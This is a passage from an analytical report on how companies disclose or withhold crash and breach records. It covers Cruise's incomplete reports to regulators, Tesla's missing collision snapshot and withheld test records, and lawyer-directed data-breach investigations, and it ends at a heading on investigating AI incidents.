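Cruise's staff planned instead to play the full video for regulators and wait for questions. Quinn Emanuel found notes of a meeting held to prepare for a call with NHTSA on the morning of October 3. At that meeting, the deputy general counsel apparently described the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it.

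NHTSA never asked about the dragging because it did not properly see that part of the video. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video after the first impact to take questions and did not restart it. None of the six Cruise employees on the call mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., after the agency asked for it.

An hour later Cruise filed its first written report. NHTSA's order required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but the report left out the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had written the draft, which the deputy general counsel and others had to approve. In its ten-day report, Cruise again left out the dragging and said there were no updates. It described the dragging in its third report, on November 3, after GM pressed it to do so.

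Accounts differ on whether Cruise played the full video at a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's permits. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled that it did. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer but could not determine which account was right. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. According to one employee, a colleague said afterwards that "we dodged a bullet".

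Some evidence counts against a deliberate plan to hide the dragging. Cruise said it showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments on October 3 and discussed the dragging with them. It also sent the same video to NHTSA, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and an obsession with correcting the press.

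The law firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators. It also missed two important witnesses from the team that monitored Cruise's cars remotely. According to an internal interviewer's notes, one had seen and heard the bumps, and the other had seen the car pulling over. The lawyers did not learn of them until after Cruise's mass layoffs in December 2023. One then declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw that night.

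Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, thinks Cruise behaved normally for a technology company, and was probably more open than most large ones would have been. If so, AI developers with a similar culture may not consider it misconduct to give an incomplete account unless a specific rule requires a complete one.

### Penalties and settlements

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the car's behaviour was unsafe and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Chapman's *NHTSA* (2024), an Associated Press story. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November.

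The fines were small by comparison. California's utilities commission had also accused Cruise of withholding information. Liedtke (2024) reports that Cruise offered $75,000 to settle, and the commission approved a $112,500 payment in June 2024. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully.

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and accepted responsibility for the charge. That acceptance is hard to reconcile with its own lawyers' finding on intent, but a company may accept such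 a charge to avoid a trial, so the agreement does not prove what individual employees intended.

The injured woman reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*. Because the Nissan had caused the first collision, the dragging was probably the strongest part of her claim, and Cruise's video was excellent evidence of it. Liability may therefore have compensated her well. But as in Tempe, no trial made the company's records public.

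Most of what we know about Cruise's internal discussions became public because of regulators. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the DMV suspended its permits. Lawyers had marked the firm's report as privileged, but a judge at the utilities commission ordered Cruise to attach it to a public filing, and Cruise released it a few days before the deadline. The U.S. Attorney's Office later gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings and for sharing some privileged documents.

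The case is only weak evidence that fear of lawsuits makes companies hide things. Cruise's messages from those days are mostly about headlines, critics and its relations with regulators. Cruise's October 3 meeting with the DMV's director was originally about expanding its fleet. Staff did cite legal concerns a week later, when deciding how to respond to the DMV's request for a longer video, but reputation and permits seem to have mattered more.

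Cruise's partial accounts failed because several agencies could compare what they had received. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and NHTSA learned of it from the video, not from Cruise's written report. Companies can omit things much more easily from a written summary than from an original recording, so a reporting rule requiring both would be harder to evade. Such a rule would work less well for development records. No camera recorded Uber's decision to use a single operator, so the NTSB had to reconstruct it from interviews with the people who ran the programme and the documents they had kept.

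## Tesla and the missing crash data

The test cars in Tempe and San Francisco belonged to the companies running them. Tesla collects similar data from cars it has sold. After a serious crash, the car sends Tesla a detailed recording within minutes. The owner, the police and anyone the car has injured depend on Tesla to find the recording and hand it over. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal lawsuit in Florida, Tesla said for more than a year that it had no such recording, although it had received one on the night of the crash.

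On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder (Carrier Management, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was badly hurt.

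### The collision snapshot

The car's Autopilot computer packaged the data from the crash, including camera video and readings from other systems in the car, into what Tesla calls a collision snapshot. Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains that a car normally compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla, whose system unpacks it and spreads the files across its servers. Staff can find the files through two indexes, one based on the identity of the car's computer and the other on the trip.

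Tesla can use these files to make an augmented video, which replays the crash with labels for what the car detected and the path it planned. The video offers more than an event log but less than an explanation, because it can show that the software planned to drive through a parked SUV but can't show why it chose that path.

After the Key Largo crash, Tesla's server confirmed within minutes that it had received the snapshot. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas routinely do. Unlinking marks the storage space as free, so the data remains until something overwrites it.

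The Benavides family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. In May 2023 the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could find no snapshot under either index and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had already produced all the log data it had.

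The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers and released them to the plaintiffs in August 2024. Both sides inspected them on October 30. Tesla extracted more log data but still no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the whole snapshot from the Autopilot computer, along with proof that Tesla had received it in 2019.

According to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, the plaintiffs' lawyers flew in a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He found the key data within minutes in a copy of the crashed car's computer memory. Tesla later admitted that it had held the data from the start.

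### Concealment or clumsy searching

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla hid the snapshot deliberately. David Riso, who investigated the crash for the highway patrol, testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, and that the lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to write. Tesla answered the letter with call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but not the snapshot. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which openly favors the plaintiffs, quotes Riso's testimony from the trial transcripts.

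In June 2019 Riso took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

The most serious evidence came from a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team, who testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had indexed the snapshot properly and that somebody later tried to remove it. If so, the attempt was incomplete, since Tesla eventually acknowledged having the data on its servers.

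Tesla says that its search failed and that it drew the wrong conclusion. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and blamed a "ridiculous perfect storm". He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the snapshot, because it showed that McGee had time to react.

Some of the facts fit this account. Tesla handed over the forward-facing video and some of the logs, and it agreed on terms for the plaintiffs' hacker to extract the data himself. It also left the evidence on its own servers for more than five years, which a company determined to destroy it presumably would not have done.

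Smith's claim that the snapshot helped Tesla is less convincing. In the augmented video the hacker made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, distances a car covers in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. An attentive driver could have seen the end of the road much earlier, which supports Tesla's case against McGee. But the video also shows that the car detected the SUV and still planned a path through it. The plaintiffs said that other log data, which Tesla had also been slow to produce, would show the radar picking up the SUV from more than 350 feet away.

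The judge's order does not settle why Tesla's indexes had no entry for the snapshot. If a software fault was responsible, the search was careless but honest, but if a person removed the entries, it's hard to believe that nobody at Tesla knew the data had existed. The best evidence of which happened is in Tesla's own systems.

### The judge's finding

Bloom ruled on April 14, 2025, three months before the trial. The plaintiffs had asked her to decide the whole case in their favour, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Their experts had recovered the data, so Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic evidence, did not apply. She applied the part of Rule 37 on disobeying discovery orders. For the harshest sanctions, it too requires bad faith or wilful disobedience. The disobedience must also have harmed the other side's case, and a milder sanction must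 be inadequate.

She found insufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and called its failure negligent. She also found that the delay had not damaged the plaintiffs' case, because they now had everything they had requested and enough time to use it. But they had spent a lot of money getting it, so she ordered Tesla to reimburse the lawyers' and experts' fees connected with the snapshot and the augmented video. Tesla may already have paid much of that amount.

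Bloom found that the plaintiffs had not met the "exceptionally high" burden of proving intent. She said she was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld anything, but her finding does not prove that its search was innocent.

The order also gives companies little reason to search carefully. The plaintiffs weakened their own argument for a severe sanction by recovering the data themselves. Tesla had to pay their expenses, which are small compared with the damages at stake in a fatal crash, and it would probably have paid nothing if they had failed to recover the data.

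### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Tesla could have settled for much less. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs were willing to accept $60 million before the trial, but Tesla refused. The plaintiffs said they had rejected a confidential offer from Tesla because they wanted the public to know how it had deceived them. If they had accepted that offer, we would probably know very little about the snapshot.

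In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court (No. 26-10858). The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla.

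Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argues in its own brief that Tesla should pay no punitive damages. It points out that the jury heard only strict liability claims, while Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct comparable to manslaughter. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash.

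The trial supports one of Jacob and Shapira's concessions about strict liability. The case was formally about whether a car was defective, but a claim for punitive damages brought in a great deal of evidence about Tesla's conduct.

### Whether the dispute moved the jury

In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the missing data had inflamed the jury. It complained that three witnesses had testified only about the data and that the plaintiffs had talked of a cover-up throughout the trial. By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled near the end of the trial that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages. Florida courts award punitive damages for the conduct that caused the injury, and the data dispute came afterwards. But Tesla says she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that its handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects, and refused to give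 the jury a corrective instruction.

Tesla also quoted Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' main liability expert, who had told the press that the jury understood the punitive damages to be due to Tesla's "cover up of a lot of the data". The plaintiffs had asked for $54 million for Angulo's losses, but the jury put them at $70 million, which may be another sign that the jury was angry.

None of this comes from a juror, and Tesla has a strong motive to blame the data dispute for the verdict, because improper evidence is a ground for a new trial. Within days of the verdict, Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who testified against Toyota, and Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works with Tesla crash data, offered other explanations in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). They pointed to Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep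 Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for. They also noted that the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to Tesla's terms. Koopman hadn't yet seen the trial transcripts and called his comments a "hot take".

Tesla had won its two earlier jury trials over Autopilot, but comparing them with *Benavides* doesn't isolate the effect of the crash data, because the people injured in the earlier crashes were riding in the Tesla, not bystanders.

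The dispute probably affected the punitive award more than the finding of fault. The plaintiffs had substantial evidence of a design defect apart from the dispute, and assigning Tesla a third of the blame was not extreme, given that the driver was looking for his phone. To award $200 million in punitive damages, the jury needed a much worse opinion of the company. If the missing data shaped that opinion, the jury punished Tesla for it far more heavily than the judge had, and on a ground she had ruled out. Other companies cannot easily predict such a penalty, and the appeals court may still remove it.

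### If the computer had not survived

By mid-2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. They could still have argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on that road and monitored McGee better. McGee said he had been using Autopilot, so they might have won.

But the jury would not have seen the car detect the SUV and the pedestrian. The plaintiffs would have had no proof that Tesla had received a snapshot, and Tesla's explanation that the car had never sent one was plausible. There would have been no order to pay costs and much less evidence of a cover-up. Whatever Tesla had intended, the plaintiffs would have been in the same position as if it had successfully deleted the data.

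The computer survived because the police had removed it from the wreck and kept it for five years. Normally an insurer writes the car off and sells what is left. Nelson has seen parts from such cars end up "strewn all over North America". Koopman advises anyone in a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the car's computer, in case Tesla "mysteriously loses your data".

Data on a computer in police storage can still be lost, because switching the computer on can start software updates and other automatic processes that may write over unlinked files. In 2024, according to greentheonly, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. He objected that he would recommend exactly this to someone who wanted to destroy the evidence. But the suggestion could equally have come from engineers who thought this was the normal way to read a computer.

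### Crashes in which the data helps Tesla

Vehicle data has often cleared Tesla's software. In April 2021 a Model S hit a tree in Spring, Texas, and burned, killing both men inside. Rescuers found nobody in the driver's seat, and local police initially said that nobody had been driving, but the NTSB concluded that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash (Fortune, 2023). The car could not have been using Autopilot's steering, because the street had no lane lines. The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage, but a standard crash recorder survived and showed that someone had been pressing the accelerator.

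More recently, on June 19, 2026, a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that a driver-assistance feature had been on, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. The system, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), was on, but data from the car showed that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

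These findings come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Shepardson (2026) notes in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that they support Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter.

Covering Katy reports that Tesla had released much the same information four days after the crash. In *Benavides*, nobody outside the company obtained the snapshot for more than five years, and then only with a hacker's help. Theory predicts this difference, but two cases seven years apart cannot prove the theory. Tesla may have improved its systems in the meantime, and its staff may genuinely have failed to find the earlier snapshot.

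The Katy data shows that the driver pressed the pedal but not whether he meant to. We would need Tesla's development records to learn whether it had considered limiting acceleration on a street that ends at a house, or what its tests had shown about drivers who press the wrong pedal. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause of the crash.

### Dealings with regulators

Tesla's early publication of crash data has caused trouble before. In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. A week later, while Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation, it published a blog post saying that the car had warned Huang earlier in the drive to hold the wheel and had not detected his hands on it in the six seconds before the crash.

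Both statements were accurate, but Tesla's post left out details that the NTSB published in its preliminary report that June. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. The car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, and it had sped up from 62 to almost 71 mph in the last three seconds.

In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had withdrawn voluntarily so it could keep informing the public. Without party status, Tesla could no longer follow the investigation as a participant, but the NTSB could still demand data from it. The NTSB later found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. Tesla settled with his family in April 2024, just before the trial was due to begin.

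Tesla has been much less open than Waymo with the crash reports it must file. NHTSA's standing order, the one Cruise violated, also covers driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. The order lets companies ask the agency to keep some details confidential as business information. Tesla has routinely asked it to do so for the written account of each crash and the version of the software involved. NHTSA can read both, but they are blacked out in the public database. Waymo's written accounts are mostly public.

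When the *Washington Post* sued for the missing details, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. That may be true, but customers, researchers and injured people want the details so they can make much the same judgment.

In August 2025, three weeks after the *Benavides* verdict, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened, when the order allowed only days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. This makes the innocent explanation in *Benavides* a little more plausible, since Tesla evidently did have trouble keeping track of its crash data. It also shows that Tesla had felt little pressure to fix the problem.

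### Withheld test records

Another Florida lawsuit concerns Tesla's development records. In September 2021 Nicholas Garcia was speeding through an intersection in a Model 3 when the car hit a hump in the road and crashed. He and his passenger, Jazmin Alcala, 19, died. Their families blame a defect or a faulty repair, because Garcia had taken the car to Tesla with steering and suspension problems a few days before the crash.

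In November 2023 the court ordered Tesla to hand over its tests of driving over speed bumps and uneven surfaces. Tesla's lawyers said they had already produced everything. Judge Michael Robinson found this untrue in an order of October 24, 2025, quoted in Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit*. Tesla had withheld a test on a surface very similar to the hump in the road. It had also said it could not find any test incident reports, although it had thousands of pages of them and its own witness testified that staff could open them by clicking links.

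Four days before the sanctions hearing, Tesla produced about 123,000 pages. Robinson found that it had intentionally removed the file names and other identifying data to make the pages harder to use. He concluded that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard for two court orders. (Electrek later attributed this finding to *Benavides* by mistake.)

Robinson found deliberate misconduct and Bloom found only negligence, but both imposed essentially the same sanction, an order to pay the other side's costs. Robinson also warned that he could strike out Tesla's defences if there were further violations. The family of a 19-year-old woman, apparently Alcala's, has since asked for a ruling that would end the case, claiming that Tesla still refuses to hand over records of underbody impact tests (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

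The suit concerns suspension tests, but an AI developer could handle a model's safety tests in the same way. A company can nominally comply with a request for documents by handing over a huge number of unlabelled files, and the other side may run out of time or money before it finds the important ones.

### Settlements since the verdict

After winning in Miami, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, planned to ask another jury for more than $1 billion over the death of a 15-year-old boy in California. Tesla settled that case in September 2025, before trial.

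In 2026 Tesla also settled, on secret terms, with the daughter of Johna Story, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports. Story had stopped on an Arizona highway in November 2023 to direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun, and a Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her. It was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

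The *Benavides* verdict may have made Tesla more willing to settle, since the company had turned down a $60 million settlement and then lost $243 million at trial. If so, the large award to one family has made other families' lawyers less likely to present Tesla's records in open court. Two later settlements are too few to establish that Tesla became more willing to settle, and it had settled at least four such cases before the verdict.

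Bloomberg was still able to reconstruct the Arizona crash, partly from videos and photographs it obtained through public-records requests. The crash also prompted a NHTSA investigation, which the agency expanded in March 2026. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, Full Self-Driving did not detect that conditions such as glare were impairing its cameras until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of the same kind. NHTSA can still demand documents from Tesla, although the settlement ended the daughter's right to do so.

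### Who can read the data now

Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data, and that if a car crashed today, he could not extract the snapshot from it. He is well placed to know, but he is the only source for this change and gives no date for it, so we cannot tell whether Tesla was responding to the lawsuit.

Tesla has good security reasons to lock its computers. In 2020 greentheonly bought discarded Tesla computers online and found former owners' personal data on them. In 2023 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin broke into an Autopilot computer by briefly disturbing its power supply, and recovered a video that a previous owner had deleted. Anyone who can recover unlinked crash data from a wreck can probably recover a stranger's travel history too. Both discoveries came before the verdict, so Tesla might well have tightened access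 even if nobody had sued.

But a company can encrypt a car's data against thieves and still give the owner, or a court-appointed expert, a way to read it, so security is not a reason for Tesla alone to hold the key. Tesla already lets others read some of its data. It sells the equipment for reading its cars' standard crash recorders, as federal rules require. Koopman says that claimants commonly obtain a large spreadsheet of the driving data Tesla keeps on its servers, including whether Autopilot was on and whether the driver braked.

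The snapshot contains much more, but outsiders still depend on Tesla to say whether it exists. If greentheonly is right about the tighter controls, they also can no longer check Tesla's answer. Tesla can replay a crash much as its software perceived it, while an injured person may get only a spreadsheet and the public only a crash report with the description blacked out.

A different rule could close part of this gap without making the cars easier to hack. The car already notifies Tesla's server when it has sent a snapshot, and the server confirms that the snapshot has arrived. The rule could require Tesla to send the owner a copy of that confirmation at the same moment, with an identifier for the file. The copy would contain no information about the crash, but Tesla could no longer say that the car had never sent the data.

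## Data-breach investigations run by lawyers

The test records that Tesla withheld in the Florida suspension case existed before anyone sued, but the most useful document about a data breach usually has to be written after the hackers break in. Somebody has to work through the company's event logs to find out how the hackers got in and which safeguards failed. Companies often hire a security firm to do this, and customers whose data the hackers took would like to read its report.

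After a data breach, many companies call a law firm first and let the lawyers direct the investigators, because two doctrines can then help keep the investigators' report from claimants. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, including those with consultants who help the lawyer give it. The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. A claimant can overcome work-product protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get the equivalent another way without undue hardship.

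Neither doctrine covers the underlying facts. Claimants can still obtain the logs through discovery and pay their own experts to interpret them, but the company may be able to withhold its own investigators' account of what the logs mean. Outside lawyers commonly direct these investigations. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that they directed 49% of its investigations in 2020 (cited in Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*).

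### Court rulings on breach reports

Almost every breach investigation has both a legal and a business purpose, so judges must decide which one mattered more. When a company claims work-product protection, they commonly ask whether it would have commissioned much the same report even if a lawsuit had been unlikely, and the answer has depended on small details.

| Case | Protected? | What the court stressed |
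|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Yes | A separate team investigated for business purposes |
| Experian (2017) | Yes | Outside lawyers received the full report, and the company's own response team a redacted one |
| Premera (2017) | No | The investigators' task stayed the same when lawyers took over |
| Capital One (2020) | No | An earlier contract already called for much the same report |
| Clark Hill (2021) | No | There was no evidence that a supposed second investigation took place |
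| Marriott (2021) | Yes | The consultants helped lawyers with a narrow legal problem |

In the Experian case, the judge reasoned that if the report's main purpose had been to fix the network, the response team would have received the full report. A company could therefore strengthen its legal position by telling its own engineers less.

The Capital One ruling was the most influential. In July 2019 the bank discovered that a hacker had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the bank and the law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant, a security firm the bank already had on retainer. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers that September. The lawyers passed it to the bank's legal department and board, four regulators, an outside accountant and about 50 employees.

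In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld an order requiring Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the claimants (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). Everyone accepted that lawsuits had been likely when Mandiant began work. But Mandiant's new agreement with the bank covered the same services as the old one, and the bank had first paid for them from a fund for "business critical" expenses. The judge concluded that Mandiant would have written a similar report even without the prospect of lawsuits. The claimants received the report under a protective order, so the ruling did not make it public.

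That month the law firm Hinshaw advised companies, in *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation?*, to consider whether their investigators should write a report at all. Other lawyers drew up separate contracts for each breach, hired unfamiliar investigators or moved the cost to the legal budget. Companies could also run two investigations, as in the Target case, but most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this too expensive. Target had needed a second investigation anyway, because the payment card companies required it.

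The Circuit Rider, a journal for lawyers, counted a dozen disputes over privilege since 2015, and courts ordered disclosure in nine of them. It suggested that the losing companies may have put repairing the damage ahead of preserving privilege. Companies can also lose protection by sharing their findings. In 2023 a court held that a medical debt collector had given up protection for its full report by sending a shorter version to outside companies that might sue it.

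In October 2025 an appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, gave companies more hope by protecting the internal investigations of FirstEnergy, an energy company implicated in a bribery scandal. It held that attorney-client privilege depends on whether the company sought legal advice, "not what it later does with that advice" (quoted in Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Restores Privilege Protections in In re FirstEnergy Corp. Mandamus Decision*). The case did not involve hacking, but *How ‘FirstEnergy’ Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026), written by defence lawyers in The Legal Intelligencer, argues for using it to protect breach reports and advises companies to treat a breach as a legal event from the start.

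Debevoise, Capital One's former law firm, remains cautious. Its *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) recommends limiting who sees the report and defining the investigators' task as helping the lawyers. It adds that "Remediation should not be part of that scope." A company that follows this advice needs some other way to get its experts' recommendations for preventing the next breach.

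### What investigators no longer write down

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others to find out how such advice works in practice. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer had received written reports in about three quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling, and in about a quarter or fewer afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

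Lawyers were more willing to have a report written when the company had good security and the hackers got in anyway. They were least willing when security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. A written report is therefore least likely for the breaches that offer the most lessons, as the logging model would predict.

When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it closely. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. If investigators listed nine improvements and the company made only three, the list could become evidence of negligence after the next breach.

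These habits also kept information from the company's own engineers. Many lawyers limited important discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Technical staff would join a call to explain part of the network and then have to leave. Lawyers often passed on the investigators' advice by word of mouth, and some investigators said the lawyers got it wrong or left parts out. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to the person who has to block them. Without a written recommendation, engineers also found it harder to persuade senior managers to pay for improvements.

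Many lawyers replied that a spoken briefing was enough, or that they could summarise the advice in their own memo, which a court would be more likely to protect. A few disagreed and asked for written recommendations.

Courts rarely protect security audits and simulated attacks done before a breach from disclosure, because companies carry them out as ordinary business. Premera, a health insurer, had to hand over its earlier technology audits even though lawyers had supervised them. Some lawyers toned down alarming findings, and one told a security firm to leave a bad assessment in draft. But most interviewees thought that companies kept testing because they cared more about preventing a breach than about avoiding a damaging document. This is evidence against the strongest version of the avoidance theory, which Wagner drew from makers of toxic products who did not test them. A company that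 skips a security test may suffer the next breach itself, whereas an untested chemical mostly harms people other than its maker.

### How far to trust the interviews

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They found many of their subjects through insurers' lists of approved law firms and recommendations from other interviewees. They did not speak to companies' in-house lawyers, who might know better what engineers eventually learned. They also did not record the interviews, because recording made people uncomfortable. At least two of the researchers attended each interview, and they later sent all the participants a summary to check.

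There is fairly strong evidence that lawyers discourage written reports, because the lawyers admitted it and Hinshaw's advice is consistent with this. The evidence that this makes companies less secure is weaker. It comes largely from investigators, who have a commercial interest in recommending further work, and the study did not compare later breaches at companies with and without full reports.

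Fear of liability may not be the whole explanation. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and many suits end before discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms exaggerate the danger to keep control of a profitable business.

### Insurers and the investigation

Insurers helped put lawyers in charge of breach investigations. Many companies with cyber insurance must call a hotline after a breach, and one investigator said the hotline often connects them directly to a law firm. Some of these firms handle so many cases that people in the business call them "breach mills". Investigators depend on these firms for work, and one described the lawyer as "the most important client".

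Insurers almost never received anything in writing from these investigations, even though they pay for many of them and could use the findings to set prices. Lawyers gave them brief factual updates by phone, partly because sharing a report might waive privilege and partly because the insurer might use it to refuse a claim or raise the premium.

Insurers mostly accepted not seeing the investigation reports because they would also have to pay if a leaked report helped claimants win. Some feared losing customers to less demanding rivals, and others did not know what data they needed. After heavy losses from ransomware in 2020, one underwriter rebuilt their insurer's pricing model from personal understanding, "not from real data". In one exception, a foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and the policyholder handed it over.

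Regulators' success in getting information depended on their power. A state insurance regulator that could revoke a company's licence usually got answers. Another regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because by then there usually weren't any.

### The case for privilege, and proposals to change it

Lawyers cannot tell a company whom it must notify, or whether it should settle, until they know what happened. Employees may say less if they expect claimants to read all of it, and managers may order a narrower investigation or none at all. Early theories are also often wrong. In one case, the chief executive immediately concluded that hackers had got in through the IT director's compromised computer, but timestamps showed that the breach had started earlier. A jury could easily misread an email containing that first theory.

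Capital One argued that the order against it would lead companies to drop their security firms or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The judge replied that companies could use different firms, contracts or teams. Several investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that hiring a new firm slows the work, because the firm has to learn the network while the hackers may still be inside.

The study's evidence does not favour simply abolishing privilege, although its title blames it. Lawyers discouraged written reports more after the courts made protection less certain. If there were no protection at all, they might discourage reports further, and claimants with a right to see the reports might find that none had been written. Companies write security audits when they need them, even though the audits are discoverable, but after a breach they can get by, though badly, with a phone call instead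 of a written report.

Earlier proposals would have created a privilege for cybersecurity work in general. Schwarcz and colleagues think this goes too far, because it would hide evidence of how a company protected its data before the breach. Their own proposal has two parts:

- A new privilege would cover the response to a breach, whether or not a lawyer was involved. The company could share its findings with insurers, regulators and others without losing protection.
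- Companies would have to disclose standard information about serious breaches. In the most ambitious version, an independent firm or automated tool would preserve the evidence for claimants and regulators.

They also suggest extending to breaches the usual rule against using later improvements as proof of negligence.

This resembles the arrangement in aviation, where Congress limits the use of some evidence but a public agency investigates. It has similar weaknesses. Claimants would lose the most expert account of the breach and have to pay someone to produce another from the raw data. If the company wrote the disclosure itself, its lawyers would edit that too, which is a good reason to prefer independent collection. Companies would also welcome the privilege and resist the disclosure rules, so legislators might pass only the privilege, which would leave claimants worse off than they are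 now.

### Investigating AI incidents

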